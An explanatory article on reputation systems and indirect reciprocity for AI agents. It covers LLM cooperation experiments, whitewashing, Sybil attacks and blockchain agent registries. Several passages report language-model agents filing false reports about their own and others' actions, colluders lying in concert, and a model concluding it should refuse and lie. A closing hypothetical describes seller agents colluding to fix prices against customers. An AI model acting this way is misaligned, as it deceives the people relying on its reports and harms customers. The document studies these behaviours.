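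- If everyone knows when the game ends, helping in the last round can't bring any return, so everyone refuses. Helping in the round before is then pointless too, and the same argument applies all the way back to the first round. Universal refusal is the only equilibrium, even if all acts are public.
- If the game has no end but only the recipient learns what the donor did, refusing is again the only equilibrium, because the recipient will never meet the donor again.
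- If the game has no end and acts are public, or recipients report them publicly, cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as the discount factor γ is at least c/b.

To see where the last condition comes from, suppose everyone helps and each agent alternates between giving and receiving. Starting with its turn as donor, an agent can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

If an agent that refuses never receives help again, it can expect a payoff of 0 at best. Helping is therefore at least as good if γb ≥ c. In our running example, γ must be at least 0.2, much as for the reinforcement learners.

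Cooperation is possible under this condition but not guaranteed. If donors ignore the reports, a good reputation brings no benefit, so every donor does best by refusing to give. In the cooperative equilibrium, recipients' reports don't affect their own payoffs, so they gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

The proof for the version with gossip has a gap. In the proof, recipients report every refusal, and donors refuse to help anyone reported for refusing. A donor with a clean record would therefore do better to help a known defector than to refuse, which is the familiar weakness of image scoring. If the audience follows simple standing instead, cooperation is an equilibrium under the same condition, γ ≥ c/b.

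### What the agents did

In the main experiment, nine agents played with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, as in our example. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models five times each. The table shows how often donors helped. They class the first four models in the table as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. The game had no stated end except in the last column, and γ was 0.99 unless the heading gives another value.

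| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can cooperation be an equilibrium?** | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat)** | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning)** | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
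| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |

In the open-ended game, cooperation ranged from 0% to 36% without gossip and from 60% to 100% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini came closest to what the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini helped almost everyone whenever there was gossip, even when it had no selfish reason to. Llama 4 Maverick followed no obvious logic, since it cooperated far more when the game had a known end than when the discount factor was 0.5.

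All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The runs were also short. In Zhu and colleagues' study, each agent made only four decisions as donor, too few for slow breakdowns to show up. If intended help fails one time in a hundred, about 96% of labels are still good after four rounds, even in a population of image scorers.

The "open-ended" games were also endless only in the prompt. Nine agents can have only 36 encounters if no pair meets twice, and every version of the donation game stopped there, whether the agents expected an endless game or a fixed end. The discount factor, too, affected agents only through the prompt.

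Results in other games were more mixed. When both members of a pair decided simultaneously, cooperation with gossip ranged from 17% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 100% (DeepSeek's reasoning mode). GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time even without gossip. In a simulated market, publishing buyers' reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek's reasoning mode, but only from 82% to 83% with o4-mini. Buyers could choose their sellers, so the market is closer to partner choice.

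### Defectors, liars and simpler signals

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals spread. They then tried two colluding agents that always refused, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience. No two agents meet twice, so an agent refused by one colluder can't use that experience against the same colluder later, but it does learn that the other colluder's praise was false.

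Some agents also made false reports without being told to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite congratulated an agent on cooperating when that agent had just refused, and Qwen3 condemned an agent for refusing when that agent had just helped.

Letting donors publish reports of their own actions damaged cooperation more for some models. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2 and from 69% to 0% with Qwen3. Llama's reports were truthful 15% of the time, the same as its rate of helping, so it seems to have claimed to have helped every time. DeepSeek's reasoning mode stayed at 100%, and o4-mini fell only to 94%. Both almost always reported truthfully.

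Finally, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the prompt didn't explain the digits, cooperation fell from 98% to 20% with o4-mini and from 94% to 10% with Llama. When the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, o4-mini cooperated 99% of the time, and three other models cooperated every time. The remaining four cooperated 13 to 33 percentage points less than they had with messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace words. But results varied widely between runs, and none of these four differences is much larger than its standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that most agents needed a shared understanding of what a report meant.

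### Which rule do models apply when they judge?

We can't learn much from ALIGN about how its agents judge someone who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation, because the agents nearly always help and so rarely face such a case. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models directly. Each of their 43,200 prompts described somebody who helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The prompts varied the names, the wording and the kind of help.

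All but one of the models generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad people, but they disagreed about refusing to help them. Most models therefore fall somewhere between image scoring and simple standing, as did the Japanese participants in the 2020 scenarios.

Among the exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule when judging dealings with people with bad reputations. Newer and larger models within a family usually moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Many judgements also changed with the situation, and to a lesser extent with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested.

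Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who judged each other as the models do, again with a benefit of five times the cost. With public reputations, people cooperated about 96% of the time under rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which was close to stern judging, therefore produced the most cooperation. With private opinions it produced the least, almost none, as theorists would expect of stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

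GPT-4o did worse than its closeness to simple standing would suggest, because it sometimes approved of refusing to help good people. Most recipients in a cooperative population are good, so even a small departure from the rule in judging how they are treated can matter a great deal.

Telling a model what to aim for can backfire. When Pires and colleagues asked models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. That is reasonable if opinions are private, but simple standing and stern judging both produce more cooperation when reputations are public.

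Judging groups seems to be even harder. Wei and colleagues proposed a rule for public goods games, "all good, help; one bad, halt", and tested language models against it. Given more social information, the models were more likely to punish by withholding help, but they still didn't follow the whole rule.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Reasoning models* write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that several of these models cooperated poorly. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent got 20 tokens and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Contributions to a group's pool grew by 60% before its members shared them equally.

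Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The four ordinary models never gave that little, and their average contributions ranged from 14 to 19 tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time. o1-preview contributed 9 tokens on average and free-rode 51% of the time, though these figures come from a single run. Agents that stopped contributing often justified this by citing the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

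The pattern isn't uniform. Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Free-riding went from 7% to 0% to 30%, but the highest setting, too, had only one run.

Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models aren't inherently less cooperative, but follow incentives more closely. The design of the public goods game supports this. Agents got new identifiers each round and couldn't send messages, so nobody could build a reputation. If all seven joined the same group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token it gave. Punishment could have made contributing worthwhile, but it also costs tokens, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others. The two sets of results are compatible, since reasoning models often refused to cooperate when that earned them more, and cooperated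 in ALIGN when a reputation was valuable.

The best comparison in ALIGN uses the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with its reasoning mode on and off. It behaved almost identically either way in the donation game, whether the game was open-ended or had a known end. But reasoning reduced cooperation from 27% to 0% when the discount factor was 0.1, and raised it from 68% to 100% in the simultaneous game with gossip. This fits the idea that reasoning makes agents follow incentives more closely, but the comparison covers only one model.

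Chat models that help without a selfish reason, which Zhu and colleagues describe as cooperating "irrationally", can earn more than reasoning models. When agents knew when the game would end, those using GPT-4o mini earned 1.92 per encounter out of a possible 2, while those using DeepSeek's reasoning mode earned nothing. Helping regardless of incentives reduces an agent's earnings only if somebody takes advantage of it. In the public goods game, agents using o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens per round, about the same as if nobody had contributed, while those using Llama-3.3-70B earned 46.8.

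### Reasoning or recitation?

Language models' training data includes a great deal of game theory. When an agent refuses to cooperate because the game has a known end, it may have worked out the consequences, or it may have recognised a textbook problem and repeated the answer. Vallinder and Hughes warn that particular games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may rely on ideas about reputation and punishment learned in training. The learner built by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer from scratch what a report meant, based on how other agents reacted.

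Some of the explanations look like real calculation. With a discount factor of 0.5, DeepSeek's reasoning mode estimated that helping was worth about 2 and refusing about −0.33. The formula above also gives (0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2 for helping. The figure for refusing is correct for an agent that refuses once and never receives help again, but keeps helping others. Such an agent would do better to stop helping and earn 0, but helping from the start is still worth more. Both figures depend on the exact numbers in the prompt, so the model is unlikely to have copied them from a textbook.

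Other explanations use the right terms but are wrong about the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused and wrote that nothing in the game could reward or punish its action, although according to the prompt the recipient would publish a report. Qwen3 noted that the recipient would truthfully report its refusal, but still concluded that the only action consistent with equilibrium was to refuse and lie about it.

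The prompts also gave agents hints about how to reason. If the game had a known end, agents were told to use backward induction, the round-by-round argument for refusing. Otherwise, they were told to check for profitable one-step deviations. Removing the hint from the open-ended donation game barely affected DeepSeek's reasoning mode or o4-mini, but cooperation rose from 60% to 91% with Gemini and fell from 94% to 58% with Llama. Zhu and colleagues report this test only for open-ended games, so we can't tell how many refusals in games with a known end were due to the hint.

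One way to test for recitation is to disguise the game. Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the main patterns stayed much the same. A model may still recognise a familiar dilemma in a story, though.

A better test would change the correct answer while keeping the game familiar. With a discount factor of 0.15, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the benefit is 10 times the cost, but not if it is 5 times. A model that has only learned that impatient players refuse would refuse in both cases. Researchers could also vary the share of future donors who see each report. With a benefit of 5 times the cost and a discount factor of 0.9, helping to keep a good reputation is worthwhile only if more than about 22% of them see it.

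The hardest version would put the agent in a community with unfamiliar customs. Suppose donors in the public log consistently help those who refused to help last time and turn away those who helped. A self-interested agent that reasons from the log should refuse, while one that repeats what people usually write about reputation would help.

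## What does a reputation system for artificial agents need?

Artificial agents can look up a complete log before every decision, so memory limits them far less than it limits people or animals. Identity is a bigger problem. Unlike a person's reputation, which stays with one body, an agent's reputation belongs to an account. Whoever runs the agent can open one new account or a thousand, copy the agent, or quickly replace the language model behind it. Designers have to deal with this first, because every assessment rule depends on observers knowing whose act they are judging.

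### Starting again under a new name

Suppose an agent refuses to help, saves c, and returns under a new name. If others help newcomers like everyone else, the refusal costs it nothing. Computer scientists call this *whitewashing*. The simplest remedy is to make newcomers wait. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. If newcomers get no help for k rounds, the returning agent misses b in each of them, so refusing doesn't pay if

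b(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ c.

In our running example (b = 5, c = 1), a one-round wait is enough if δ is at least 0.2. A longer wait hardly helps with less patient agents, since even an endless wait fails if δ is below about 0.17.

Honest newcomers have to wait too. Suppose one agent in ten leaves each round and is replaced by a newcomer, so δ is 0.9. The last column below shows the average payoff when everybody is honest. This payoff would be 4 if newcomers got help immediately.

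| Rounds without help | What a returning refuser loses | Help an honest newcomer misses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| **1** | 4.5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| **3** | 12.2 | 15 | 2.9 |
| **6** | 21.1 | 30 | 2.1 |

Refusing newcomers for one full round is more than enough when the saving is 1. Established agents could instead refuse them only 22% of the time, which would keep the average payoff at about 3.9.

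The wait has to be longer if an agent can gain more by cheating. Deterring an agent that can steal a payment worth 20 takes a wait of six rounds, and no wait will deter a theft worth more than 45. But if the wait is longer than 15 rounds, newcomers have no reason to help either, because one that refuses and changes its name again delays the first help it receives by only one round.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, argue that a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat. Clients entrust more business to an agent with a long and excellent record, so it has more to steal. One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, but this also makes honest work more expensive.

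Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a community could avoid mistreating newcomers in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players meet at random and can freely change their names. One option is to trust newcomers only if nobody defected in the previous round, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would almost never be trusted. They proved that, in large populations with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, payoffs in this equilibrium are about 5% lower than under full cooperation.

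Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005) found a larger loss in a donation game with image scores. Discriminators could keep out whitewashers only by helping strangers less than half the time. Once the whitewashers were gone, this caution kept the average payoff below half its maximum. Nowak and Sigmund had found that selection favours discriminators who trust strangers, but their defectors couldn't change names. The limit of one half depends on half the players starting with a good score. If everybody does, discriminators can sometimes help strangers more often and still keep whitewashers out.

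An entry fee can replace the wait. In our example, a fee of about 1.1 for each new name would remove the gain from refusing once. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich participants may exclude poor ones.

They prefer to give each person one identifier per community, which nobody can replace. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't had one before, then signs the new identifier without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other members can check the signature, but even the intermediary doesn't know which identifier belongs to whom. Members cooperate only with people who have an identifier, so newcomers who have one don't need to wait for cooperation.

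However, a person may have good reasons to run several agents, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends one basic credential per person, with every agent visibly tied to the person responsible for it. Others could then count one agent's misconduct against all the agents that person runs.

### Fake identities and mutual praise

An operator can also use many names at once. If a reputation system counts endorsements, a thousand fake agents can praise each other and look better than an honest agent with ten satisfied clients. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*.

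One defence is to give more weight to praise from those who have themselves earned praise. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina developed this idea for file-sharing networks, where some computers ("peers") passed off junk as real files, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good downloads for every other peer, and treats negative results as zero. It then converts the results into shares that add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out enormous scores. The system repeatedly updates everyone's trust with

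trust in k = (1 − a) × [sum over all peers j of (trust in j × j's share for k)] + a × pₖ.

The last term sends a fraction a of all trust back to a few peers that the designers already trust, and pₖ is peer k's share of that fraction.

Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2. A divides its praise equally between B and C, and B divides its praise equally between A and C. C gives 50% to A, 40% to B, and 10% to X, which once sent it a real file. X and its accomplice Y praise only each other. Trust settles at about 40% for A, 24% for B, 26% for C, and 10% for X and Y together. If X and Y add a thousand more fakes that praise only members of their ring, the ring's total stays at 10%, because it depends on how much praise comes from outside. Without the pre-trusted peer, trust would keep flowing from C to X and never return, so the ring would eventually have all of it.

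In simulations where 40% of peers were malicious and praised each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers passed on some of the remaining fakes by mistake. Malicious peers did better if they sometimes supplied real files, although this takes resources. The method also depends on the designers' choice of pre-trusted peers, since a cheat among them would be trusted automatically.

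### The same name, a different agent

An agent can keep its name and still become unreliable. Suppose it has helped 95 times out of 100, and an update then makes it help only half the time. After 20 more encounters, its lifetime record is still 105 out of 120, or 88%. A record of its last 20 encounters would show 50%.

Animals and people rarely change this abruptly. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that existing reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address agents whose code is replaced or whose behavior differs from one subject to another.

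The same gap exists in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In an online discussion of the standard, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its language model, even though changing the model can greatly change how the agent behaves. Identities are also transferable, so a buyer can acquire one with a good record and use it for a different agent.

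A reputation system could record the model version with every act and give less weight to acts from before an update. But if every minor update turned an agent into a newcomer, operators would have a reason to put off repairs. Copies of an agent could share one name and one record, but this makes sense only as long as they behave alike. If each copy has its own name, each has to start as a newcomer.

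### What to record and how to judge it

Once names are reliable, a public log can easily show donors more than the one-fifth of records our example requires, as long as agents can't delete their own refusals.

The log should also record whom an agent refused and the recipient's reputation at the time, so that observers can excuse justified refusals. Software can store this information easily.

With shared reputations, simple standing and stern judging are both good assessment rules. The designer should state the rule and the meaning of each label, because most language models follow neither rule exactly by default.

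Shared scores are safer than private ones if agents have to decide whether a refusal was justified, because sharing prevents disagreements about who is good. However, an attacker only has to corrupt one shared score to mislead everybody. If agents must keep private scores, the designer should avoid stern judging and consider graded scores.

### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004 shows how easily this can happen. It has three registries, for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on other blockchains soon after. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

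Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Feedback records** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
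| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of pushing a score above 90** | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders, and at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that most agents' clients use.

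The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a second account. The contracts also accept almost any number as a score. Some reviewers scored from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and some entered revenue in dollars. The standard summary of an agent's feedback is a plain average, so one extreme score can outweigh all the others. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single score of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 records, from 99.9 to 0.

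An earlier draft of the standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise its reviewers. The limit would stop the single extreme entry but not a series of perfect scores. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 by adding ten ratings of 100, which would cost less than three cents on Base. Authorisation would keep strangers from posting malicious reviews, but an agent could still authorise its own fake clients.

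The flags don't prove fraud. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts they traced to the same first source of money, which some unrelated people might also share. The flagged reviewers also didn't always give high scores. Among agents that had other feedback too, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't show whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score. But manipulation is cheap even if the flags are wrong. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of pushing a score above 90.

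Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and proof that the reviewer was a client. They also suggest counting accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer. This last step is essential because a median protects a score only if fake reviewers write fewer than half the reviews.

Even a reliable version of this registry would mainly support partner choice, since clients use the ratings to find good agents to hire.

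### Making false praise expensive

Other proposals are based on what reviewers pay rather than what they write. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made over 157 days through the payment system x402. The researchers work for Circle, which issues the digital currency that agents used for most of these payments, so the company has an interest in the result.

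Anduin gives every buyer its own ratings. Suppose a buyer has spent $10 with provider P, and another customer has spent $4 with P and $6 with provider Q, which the buyer has never tried. The smallest payment linking the buyer to Q through P and the other customer is $4, so this connection adds $4 to Q's rating. If Q's owner also owns fake customers, they can pay Q any amount because the owner keeps the money. But to affect this buyer's ratings, they must also spend money with P, which has no part in the fraud.

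In a test with 813 buyers, the best version of Anduin correctly ranked first the provider that the buyer tried next for 23.6% of buyers. Ranking providers by their number of customers did this for 3.7%. To manipulate Anduin's ratings, a simulated attacker had to spend about 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts shared customers. However, the buyer test measures how well Anduin predicts purchases, not whether buyers were satisfied. A new provider also has no rating until one of its customers has paid a provider that the buyer already uses.

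AgentValve limits the damage a false reputation can do. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment can go ahead only if a path from the payer to the recipient has enough unused trust. The payment reserves that trust until the payer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up. If honest agents extend trust worth 20 to a group of cheats, the group can put at most 20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any one time, whether it has five members or 10,000.

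In tests with up to 10,000 simulated fakes, losses stayed within this limit. But approving a common payment on Ethereum cost between 4 and 21 cents, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, has the same problem. It holds clients' payments in a neutral account until an evaluator approves the work, and Ramji and colleagues say that evaluators' fees and minimum charges, such as $1, are far too high for one-cent jobs. Small payments therefore have to rely on cheaper methods, though such checks make sense for large ones.

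Anduin and AgentValve both resist fakes by starting from each user's own connections, so two honest agents can reach different conclusions about a third. This does little harm when agents use the ratings only to choose a supplier. It would matter more in a community that judges its members for refusing to help, because an observer with different ratings might condemn a justified refusal.

### Second chances and the choice of partners

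Agents need a way to recover from mistakes, and a community can't be too strict if they can easily change their names. If a bad reputation lasts ten rounds and newcomers wait only one, any agent with a bad reputation will change its name if it can, and the longer punishment will affect only those that can't. A new name should never be worth more than a bad reputation. Simple standing and stern judging work well with a one-round wait for newcomers, since a bad agent can regain its good reputation by helping once. EigenTrust gives both known cheats and strangers a trust of zero. This removes the reason to change names, but users can't tell a newcomer from a peer that has cheated them.

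A reputation system should not rely on reviewers to correct their own mistakes. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that 197 accounts had left 980 feedback records and withdrawn none. Letting old acts expire automatically is safer. Anduin counts only recent payments, and eBay's scores, as Kamvar and colleagues described them in 2003, covered the last six months.

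Letting agents choose their partners makes the assessment rule less important. In Roberts's simulations, image scoring worked as well as standing when donors could choose whom to help. But if everyone chooses the agent with the best reputation, no one chooses newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers and found that one of them was on its way to supplying almost every file it had. The leading peer varied from run to run, so its lead was largely luck.

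EigenTrust spreads downloads across peers by choosing each peer with a probability proportional to its trust and reserving a 10% chance for peers with no trust. The busiest peer then supplied only 8% of downloads, and the system prevented fake downloads just as well as before. The 10% chance gives honest newcomers a way in, but it also regularly exposes users to cheats. For agents that handle money, it would be sensible to limit such trials to small jobs.

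### Privacy and cooperation against people

A detailed public log can reveal private information as well as who is trustworthy. If a company's agents suddenly start buying data about a particular drug or a rival's suppliers, competitors could guess its plans. Entries on a blockchain are also hard to remove. ERC-8004 lets reviewers mark feedback as withdrawn, but nobody can delete the pointers to the underlying files. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online support group for people with AIDS, whose members need to know who is honest without learning each other's names.

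Their signed identifiers would help, because a person could have a different one in each community. But someone expelled from one community could then join the next with a clean record. A designer could also publish only an assessor's verdicts and keep the details private. Agents could still apply a second-order rule, but they would have to trust the assessor, and outsiders would find it harder to detect favouritism.

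A reputation system can also benefit the agents while harming everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

Suppose several agents sell the same product for different companies. An agent that keeps its price high loses 1 in sales and brings its rivals 5, while customers pay 10 more. The sellers are therefore playing our donation game. An agent that keeps its price high is "good", and one that undercuts a good rival is "bad". Stern judging allows the others to undercut a bad agent as punishment. Each time an agent keeps its price high, the sellers together gain 4 and their customers lose 10. Prices are usually public, so the agents can easily learn more than the fifth of each other's records that cooperation requires.

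Safeguards against fakes would not prevent this price-fixing, because the sellers have real identities and report truthfully. The colluding agents in the ALIGN experiment, by contrast, lied to other agents. A designer can make price-fixing harder by having customers rate sellers, instead of having sellers rate each other, and by counting an act as bad if it helps another agent at a customer's expense. But the official reputation system can't stop agents that can read public prices from keeping their own unofficial list of who is "good". To detect such a list, somebody would have to monitor how the agents affect prices, even when their ratings are good.
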